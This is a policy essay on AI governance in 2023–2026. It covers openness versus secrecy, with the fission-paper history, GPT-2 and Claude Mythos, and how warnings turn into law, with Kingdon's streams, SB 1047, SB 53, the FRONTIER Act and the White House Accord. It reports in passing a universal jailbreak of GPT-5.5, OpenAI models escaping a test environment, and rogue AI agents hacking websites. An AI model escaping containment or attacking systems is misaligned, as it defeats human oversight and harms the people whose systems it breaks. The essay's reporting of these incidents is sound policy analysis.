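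Christiano's positions in 2023 and 2026 concern different information, so the second does not reverse the first. In 2023 he defended publishing what models can do, and in 2026 he wanted to protect the methods companies use to build them. His September statement still asked developers to share evidence about risk openly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano might have given much the same picture in 2016, apart from the timing. But the timing matters, because if superintelligence could be a year away, today is already one of the later days that Christiano counted double in 2023. Giving up a day now to gain a still later one is a poor trade, particularly if weak security would make it impossible to slow down then.

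### Which information should be open?

Whether openness is dangerous depends on what a developer shares. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered several kinds of information separately:

| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | More people can use AI, and one group is less likely to control it | Rivals catch up, so the leader cannot afford to pause | Good in the short term, probably harmful close to advanced AI |
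| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | The race may become more intense | Mixed |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can find mistakes and suggest improvements | Other secrets may come out as well | Good |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have less reason to fear each other | Little | Generally good |

Bostrom worried more about close competition than about speed. If adding a safety mechanism takes six months after the rest of an AI works, a developer with a year's lead can add it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead cannot. Publishing algorithms shortens the lead, because rivals then differ mainly in their computing power and data. A shorter lead is also a problem if the safe version of an AI runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

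Christiano's calculation counts only days gained and lost, so it misses a risk of publishing algorithms. Publication could remove the leading developer's chance to pause, which would make powerful AI more dangerous even if it arrived on the same date. This objection is weaker against publishing test results, because rivals don't learn how to match a high score just by seeing it.

Bostrom thought outside criticism would be especially helpful to safety research. A developer who overestimates an AI's abilities will soon see it fail, but one who overestimates its safety may not find out until it is too late.

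He also thought that publishing algorithms long before advanced AI arrived might do little harm, since they would spread anyway. A developer could then start out open and become secretive later, as Sutskever had planned for OpenAI. But a promise to share AI's benefits is worth less if the developer can withdraw it when it starts to matter.

Bostrom reported that some experts worried a wide public debate about AI would produce "more heat than light", as they thought had happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Grace's impression, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), is that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that people wrongly picture the public as a wild god that could be awakened. If she is right, there is less reason to tell only officials and executives what AI can do.

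Some advocates of an international agreement would go much further than Christiano. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly and share all their research, so that roughly any researcher could see whatever any other could. This would remove the leads that Bostrom wanted careful developers to keep, but a developer does not need a lead to pause if its rivals have to pause too. There would also be little reason to steal research. Without an enforceable agreement, however, the same openness would create the close race Bostrom feared, so the agreement would have to come first.

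### Does publication help defenders?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers should not assume publication will help defenders as much as it does in computer security.

Publication helps defenders most when it leads to a fix that can spread quickly, such as a software update sent to millions of computers. Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits rather than software flaws. If a researcher publishes a better way to imitate voices, no software update can stop parents from trusting a caller who sounds like their child. Banks can change how they identify customers, but this takes time and money.

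The argument does not justify keeping everything quiet. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the balance varies between discoveries. The argument also applies more to methods than to warnings. Parents who know that AI can imitate voices can agree on a family password without knowing the algorithm.

### The fission papers

Physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret in 1939, but one team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, realised that if a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others, the chain reaction might power a bomb. He asked colleagues in America and France not to publish their measurements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April it reported that each split released between three and four neutrons. Within days, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German army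 that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any in existence.

A more organised attempt worked better. In June 1940 an American journal published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for journals to send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. Authors could keep their original submission dates and publish after the war, so they kept credit for their discoveries.

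The most valuable secret may have been a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Enrico Fermi and Szilard's group found in 1940 that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the figure. In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples were impure. The Germans chose heavy water instead, which was scarce and came mainly from a plant in occupied Norway that saboteurs attacked in 1943.

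The evidence does not show that Fermi's silence kept Germany from building a bomb. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, worked out that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and the army decided that sufficiently pure graphite would be too expensive. In 1942 it also concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Fermi's figure might have persuaded the Germans to pay for purer graphite and build a working reactor, which they never managed, but they would still have been a long way from a weapon.

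The silence also drew attention to the bomb project. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals for responses to his work on uranium. He found that papers on fission had stopped appearing, including those by leading nuclear physicists. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, although the missing papers gave him no information about how to build one. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. His letter was not the only reason for the Soviet programme, since Soviet spies had already obtained reports of British research.

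### GPT-2 and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It still published a description of the method. That August, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

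OpenAI gained about six months by withholding the full GPT-2 model. Outside researchers used some of that time to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it had written. The episode shows that a company gains little time by withholding a model that others can afford to copy from a published description. Because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, the episode doesn't show whether six months would have been enough to prepare for a dangerous model.

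Anthropic had a stronger reason for caution in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, and gave it to selected companies and other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld details of most of them because nobody had fixed them yet.

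Shevlane and Dafoe's objection has less force here, because defenders can repair software. Anthropic could not have given hundreds of engineers a reason to hurry while keeping the model's existence secret. Unlike silence, the announcement could also increase demand for regulation, as Cotra writes of "Mythos moments". Christiano had hoped information about capabilities would produce this kind of reaction.

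Rivals and attackers also learned from the announcement what was possible. Within months OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another model with powerful cyber capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards on those capabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch. Even if it had, defenders could no longer count on one company's restraint to keep such capabilities away from attackers.

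Restricting access to Mythos helped the organisations Anthropic had chosen more than anyone else. Small companies that maintained their own software had to wait, even though attackers might soon have a similar tool. The number of flaws defenders repaired before attackers could have found them would therefore be a better measure of the policy's success than the number Mythos found.

### When silence buys time

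A secret lasts longer if few people are in a position to rediscover it. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of making the same discovery in any month, independently of the others:

| Number of rivals | Average time until one succeeds | Chance the secret lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 53% |
| 2 | 5.3 months | 28% |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 4% |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 0.2% |

The monthly chance is an invented number, and the real chance rises once rivals know that a discovery is possible. Fermi's measurement was therefore a good candidate for secrecy, since few physicists knew the figure and a German who wanted it needed unusually pure graphite. Anyone with $50,000 and the right skills could compete with OpenAI in 2019, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model in 2026. Their methods should be easier to keep secret, unless thieves can copy them. If Christiano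 is right about the companies' security, a developer that stays silent may hide its work better from the public than from a foreign government.

Silence also works better when nobody notices it. Flyorov could see a gap in the journals because physicists had published freely until then. Frontier companies already withhold so much that a rival would learn little from one more missing paper. A company that announces a model and then withholds it can still limit who uses it, but loses most of the benefit of hiding that the model exists.

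The time gained helps only if someone uses it. After Anthropic's announcement, engineers had specific flaws to repair. If a developer hid a dangerous capability for six months, even from governments and safety researchers, it is much less clear what anyone would do with that time.

### What outsiders lose

Outsiders cannot check a claim without the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on companies' "opaque judgment". There is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a good score on a safety test means that training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the test. Secrecy therefore does more damage than it would in a field with established methods, because outsiders need to examine how a company reached its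 conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

With GPT-5.5, for example, the UK institute found the jailbreak but could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards had fixed it. OpenAI said that outside testers it had chosen had confirmed the fix, and it may well have been right. Transformer objected that the public had to rely on the company's word. Letting the institute test the final safeguards privately would have answered much of this objection without giving attackers any instructions.

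Secrecy also makes it harder to prepare. A hospital, for example, cannot decide how urgently to replace old software without knowing how well AI can attack that software. Amodei has argued that governments should start with laws that require companies to disclose information, then use the evidence to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that this is dangerously slow if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei believes.

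## How does attention turn into law?

Amodei's plan to start with disclosure and pass stricter laws later depends on legislators acting once they have the evidence, but they often don't, even when they have bills to vote on. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon's warning.

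The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of such delays in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He divided policymaking into three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop and debate proposals, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood, which give politicians a reason to act or to wait. A major change becomes likely when all three come together in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity.

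A proposal usually has to exist before a policy window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch. They write that many windows open, but "most close before anyone has the chance to exploit them".

Some invented numbers show how much a ready proposal helps. Suppose each of the three conditions holds in one month out of five, independently of the others:

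chance that all three hold in a given month = 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125

That is about once every ten years. If specialists always have a proposal ready, the chance rises to 1 in 25, or about once every two years. In reality the streams affect one another, since a bad accident can draw attention to a problem and give politicians a motive to solve it.

Kingdon's theory is mainly about how an issue gets onto the agenda. Howlett (2016) warns that it cannot simply be extended to later stages of policymaking, such as deciding whether a proposal passes. Several AI policy proposals have reached the agenda and then stalled.

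### Why polls are not enough

Public support is only one part of the politics stream. Most Americans already wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in 2023, but Congress did not create one. Politicians also listen to experts, officials and the press, who can persuade them that a popular worry is confused or premature.

Near the end of his presidency, Barack Obama asked his scientific advisers what to make of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He concluded that it did not need his attention because the threat was not immediate. A White House report in October 2016 likewise advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. That judgment was defensible when no AI could hold a sensible conversation and nobody had a detailed bill to offer. But the episode shows that a warning can reach the president without changing policy if his advisers are unconvinced.

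Public opposition sometimes succeeds without a scientific consensus behind it. It helped to slow genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Worry about climate change is probably more widespread, but it has not stopped the use of fossil fuels. One likely reason is that governments could restrict new crops and new reactors at little immediate cost, whereas whole economies already ran on oil and coal. AI is somewhere in between, because businesses already depend on existing models but not on those that have yet to be built.

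### Britain's summit

By 2023 many experts had changed their minds, or at least what they said in public. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety.

Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. They signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

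Britain could move quickly partly because in April, before the statement, the government had already announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, which later grew into the institute. Sunak could also set up the institute inside a government department without asking Parliament to pass a law. Because no law established it, the institute began with no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

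It is hard to say how much the statement contributed. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind six days before it appeared, so he had already heard their concerns in person. The statement may have mattered more by making a summit on extinction risk easier to justify, since industry leaders had just called reducing that risk a global priority.

### California tries twice

In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, published an outline of a law on catastrophic AI risk. He introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Congress had held hearings and considered many bills but passed none. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) argued that a state law therefore only had to be better than having no federal law, rather than a perfect substitute for one.

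SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down promptly. Myrow reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (2024) that lawmakers had passed the bill to prevent AI-induced "catastrophes". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

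Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and computing power, so it could miss smaller models put to dangerous uses and give the public a false sense of security. The bill addressed a recognised problem with a detailed proposal and had majorities in both chambers, but one person stopped it. Howlett thinks Kingdon's theory was not built to explain this sort of outcome.

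Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, and Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report's approach. Newsom signed SB 53 one year after his veto.

The new law, SB 53, requires much less. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out a large gap. If a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, it does not have to do anything under the law to reduce that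 risk.

Much of SB 53 also turned what companies had already promised into law. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares those promises with state laws and the European code of practice, and finds that they largely agree on how to govern frontier AI, including by publishing a safety protocol and assessing dangerous capabilities. A company that has already written a safety protocol has little reason to fight a law requiring one. The law still makes a difference, because a company can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient.

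New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the three states needed a public panic on the scale of September 2026 to pass its law.

### September 2026

The main proposals in Congress predated the warnings. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its most disputed provision, explained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

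Obernolte and Trahan developed part of this framework into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report dangerous incidents. News that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment broke the same week. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the escape as a reason for the bill in the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The escape gave the sponsors a better argument for the bill, but it cannot have inspired the framework, which already existed in June.

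Another House bill was more clearly a response to the escape. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

Coxon's warning on 8 September drew far more attention to these bills. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) recalls that politicians' earlier debates about AI had been about data centres, jobs, education and discrimination, not about AI killing people. After the warning, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. On 16 September, after the attack on Hugging Face and the researchers' warnings, ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders asking them to act on these "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead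 Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

Congress had a problem to address and plenty of proposals, but its leaders did not want to act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

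**The White House Accord.** Fifteen days after that remark, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented the agreement as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

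The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to several (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date before an auditor has found anything.

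An agreement like this can help or hinder a later law. Kingdon observed that a policy window may close because people feel they have dealt with the problem, and a signing ceremony with six chief executives could easily give that impression. But the promises made in Seoul came before SB 53, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

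The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set a single national standard. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would have displaced laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a drafting flaw meant that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the new federal duties. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version sets a federal floor, which would let states go further, and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

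The warnings may have made the bill stricter, but so may the election, because Trahan's party had just won control of the House. On the same day as the new version, three other House members released a competing outline for "sweeping, bipartisan" AI safety legislation. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to introduce their proposals again after 3 January 2027.

**California's new bills.** Newsom reacted ten days after Coxon's post by ordering state agencies to recommend, within about two months, rules on independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. California then unveiled proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

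On 7 December, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced several bills. The most ambitious is SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, describe in *Analyzing SB 27* two ways it would slow AI development. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and development, and make them wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Unlike SB 53, SB 27 is meant to change how fast companies develop AI as well as what they disclose. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

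### How long it took

The table measures each delay from the warning that most plausibly prompted the result.

| Type | Warning | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Bletchley summit and UK institute, November 2023 | 5 months |
| Voluntary | Coxon's post, September 2026 | White House Accord signed, September 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Voluntary | Coxon's post | Deadline to hire outside auditors, December 2026 | Under 4 months |
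| Voluntary | Coxon's post | Deadline for minimum standards, January 2027 | Under 5 months |
| Binding | Extinction statement | SB 1047 vetoed, September 2024 | 16 months, no law |
| Binding | Extinction statement | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 31 months |
| Binding | Coxon's post | FRONTIER Act, no vote by early December 2026 | 3 months so far |
| Binding | Coxon's post | SB 27 limits begin, April 2027, if it passes | Nearly 7 months |

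Voluntary commitments came much sooner, mainly because they need only the agreement of the people who make them. A federal law needs majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature.

The 31-month delay for SB 53 depends heavily on the starting point. The delay is only 15 months if counted from Newsom's veto, and the expert report arguably prompted the law more than the statement did. The starting point matters less for the Accord, because the delay is less than three months even if counted from the escape of OpenAI's models in July.

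SB 27 would break this pattern if it took effect on schedule. Moses explains that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and that a faster start generally requires a two-thirds vote or a special procedure. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, so lawmakers would have less than three months to pass the bill. On the ordinary timetable, a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 16 months after Coxon's post.

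### Did AI decide any votes?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and observers disagree about how much AI affected the result. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, called AI a newly prominent issue and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

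Both could be right, since an issue can be prominent without changing many votes, and few voters in Jain's June poll had made AI a priority. Candidates also talked mostly about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so even if AI decided some races, fear of extinction may have played little part.

The campaign groups' record gives some support to the view that AI mattered more. Transformer found that groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well. Voters may have punished the industry, or the safety groups may have backed more candidates who were going to win anyway in a good year for Democrats. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar candidates in similar districts, with and without the groups' support.

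The industry groups had a serious argument as well as money. Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It wanted one national standard, warning that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier models. Such spending can affect legislation even when it fails to defeat anyone, because other legislators may decide that an AI bill is not worth the trouble. Legislators may now also vote for safety rules if they believe, correctly or not, that colleagues lost seats for siding with the industry.

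### Who benefits from regulation?

David Sacks thinks AI companies ask for regulation because it would protect them from competitors. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and in November 2026 he made the same accusation about the legislation Amodei had outlined.

The charge has a sound economic basis. Suppose every developer must pay $5 million a year for audits. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The large company might gladly pay if the rule drove smaller rivals out of business.

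The bills now under discussion mostly avoid this problem by exempting small companies. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models. SB 27 applies its limits to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year. These thresholds protect start-ups, but the bills could still burden a challenger just big enough to compete with the leaders.

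A company can also benefit from a weak law that replaces stronger ones. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a plan for a federal framework that OpenAI published in June 2026, which proposed to build on recent and pending state laws. That is a reasonable starting point, but it means the most demanding federal rules might be ones the industry already follows. Critics who worry about capture should therefore examine whether a federal law would preempt state laws, as well as what compliance would cost.

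Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in his post calling AI risk a hoax, where he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. A rule strict enough to bankrupt Anthropic would not entrench it. Which complaint is more convincing depends on the bill. Capture is the bigger danger with mild rules that barely burden the largest companies, while economic damage is the bigger danger with something like SB 27.

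### Does fear make bad law?

Other opponents accept that the warnings are sincere but think frightened legislators write bad laws. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* blames SB 1047 on "shiny object syndrome", a reflex to regulate without regard to trade-offs. It also objects that the bill's definitions are vague and that no developer could meet its standard, which required assurance that a model has no hazardous capabilities at all. Wiener weakened the standard to one of reasonable care before the final vote. The objection therefore has less force against the bill that reached Newsom, though it may have helped to improve that bill.

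Kuran and Sunstein's favourite example, the Superfund law on toxic waste, supports the same concern. Congress passed it in December 1980, 28 months after the Love Canal emergency began. They argue that it led to enormous spending on a risk that was never shown to be large. If they are right, even two years of deliberation may not correct a law prompted by public alarm.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors SB 53 because it collects reports first and builds rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This approach suits harms that start small, but it works less well for a catastrophe, since the first demonstration might be the catastrophe itself. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma because a government that acts early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious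 harm. Smaller incidents, if reported, can ease the dilemma when they reveal the same weaknesses that would cause a larger one, as the attack on Hugging Face arguably did.

SB 27 shows how urgency changes what people will accept. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but says he would not have supported anything like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that the risk of a clumsy law is worth taking. Accepting that risk is reasonable if dangerous AI is that close, so a critic who sees this as fear producing bad law disagrees with him mostly about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

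### What else could explain these results?

In summer and autumn 2026, AI capabilities, incidents and public attention rose together as an election approached. Any of these could have led to the Accord. Trump may have wanted to calm voters before November, and the companies may have wanted to reassure investors before selling shares. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in their letter that rogue AI agents hacking into public websites had removed lingering doubts. If Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, the incidents alone might have produced something similar a few months later.

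The choice of cases also makes attention look more powerful than it is. A fair test would include every warning that had no effect. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause got a lot of publicity, but no pause followed. The resignations of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma had no obvious effect on legislation.

SB 53 raises the opposite difficulty, because Newsom signed it in 2025, when Pew's measure of general concern about AI had barely changed since the year before. But the proposal now asked for less than the one he had vetoed, and it had the support of his own experts. This fits Kingdon's view that specialists' slow work matters as much as public alarm. It also fits the simpler explanation that a governor will sign a bill if its sponsor removes the parts he dislikes.

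Kingdon's theory is difficult to refute with cases like these, because when a bill fails, one can always conclude that the window was not really open. The American states offer a better test, because people in all fifty saw the same warnings in September 2026. If ready proposals matter as much as Kingdon thought, states that already had detailed bills should pass laws sooner than states where people were equally worried but no bill had been drafted. California's quick start fits that prediction, but the state is also home to most of the leading companies and has a Democratic legislature that had already passed two such bills. Comparing two states with similar politics, only one of which had a bill ready, would be more convincing.

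## What kind of governance results when capabilities outrun attention?

While bills on frontier AI wait for a vote, the models they would regulate keep changing. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government could easily change it but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

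In 1905, for example, a city could have restricted cars with little disruption, but hardly anyone foresaw smog, or suburbs where people could not get to work without driving. By the time those effects were obvious, millions of families had bought homes in the suburbs, and restricting cars would have made it hard for them to get to work.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the later loss of control over a technology to groups that form around it and have an interest in keeping it. AI has acquired such groups quickly, including investors whose gains depend on its growth. Shen (2026) argues that AI worsens the dilemma because developers revise it so fast and nobody can see clearly how it works.

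Collingridge was mainly concerned with what people know. Inattention adds further delay, because legislators can know about a danger for years and do nothing until an accident or an election makes it urgent.

### How far AI can move during one bill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose which experiments to run, an ability that could help AI to build better AI. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight AI research problems. Each model described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to decide what to try next. They also recruited 24 human experts to do the same job, and compared each model's computing time with that of the best expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts.

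The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Suppose a bill takes 18 months to become a law in force, which is quicker than the 23 months California took from introducing SB 1047 to bringing in its weaker successor. If the trend lasts that long:

growth during the bill = 2^(18 ÷ 3) = 2⁶ = 64-fold

The table repeats the calculation for TasteVal's other trends, and for the ends of each 95% confidence interval:

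| What TasteVal measures | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 64-fold | 12-fold to 1,500-fold |
| Efficiency, before December 2025 | 14.0 months | 2.4-fold | 1.3-fold to 6.6-fold |
| Quality of the final result, 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 months | 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold to 4.4-fold |

The 64-fold figure is a poor forecast. A result that took an expert 40 hours of computing time would take Opus 5.5 about 17 hours, and after 64-fold growth it would take a model about 16 minutes. Some of the problems involve training a language model, where a single useful experiment could easily take more than 16 minutes, so the trend will probably slow within 18 months.

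The last row is also a reason for caution. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and looked only at how good each model's final answer was, they found no acceleration. Legislators who saw only one of the two measures would think AI was improving steadily or accelerating sharply, depending on which one they saw, even though both measures come from the same runs.

Opus 5.5 and its rivals also did well on problems that suit them, where a computer could score every answer quickly. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented idea. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, both models' efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

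Even so, evidence can change a lot while one bill is going through. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their newest trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but the shift of about 19 months is slightly longer than the imaginary bill takes to pass.

### Why a higher score is not an equal rise in danger

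Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even more dramatic. The test requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

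Astra scored 100% when the software connecting it to the test was adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard software, it scored 70.3%. Both are real achievements, but the 70.3% is better for comparing Astra with other models. The 100% shows what Astra can do with suitable software, which is closer to what a determined user could get from it.

A rise from 1% to 70% does not make a model 70 times as dangerous. The March models may have been just short of solving many of the environments, so a modest improvement was enough to solve dozens at once. Developers also tend to work hardest on the skills that well-known tests reward. A person who wants to start a pandemic needs a laboratory and materials as well as a capable model, and defenders can use better models too.

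The relation between ability and danger can also go the other way. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails:

chance of success at 80% per step = 0.8¹⁰ = 11%

chance of success at 95% per step = 0.95¹⁰ = 60%

Benchmark growth usually exaggerates the growth in danger, but it can hide a sudden jump when a model becomes reliable enough to finish a long task. A test of single steps would show success rising from 80% to 95%, which looks like ordinary progress, even though an attack that requires many steps has become more than five times as likely to work.

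### Old powers used in a hurry

A government surprised by a new AI model can apply existing laws if it has none for such models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

A gentler executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that received such a request after 12 June knew what the government could do if it refused. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the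 result a licensing system in practice.

The obvious advantage of using existing powers is speed. The Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress, and could undo its decision in less than three weeks. By Collingridge's standards, being able to reverse a decision quickly is an advantage, because he thought governments should worry less about predicting a technology's effects and more about making decisions they can correct.

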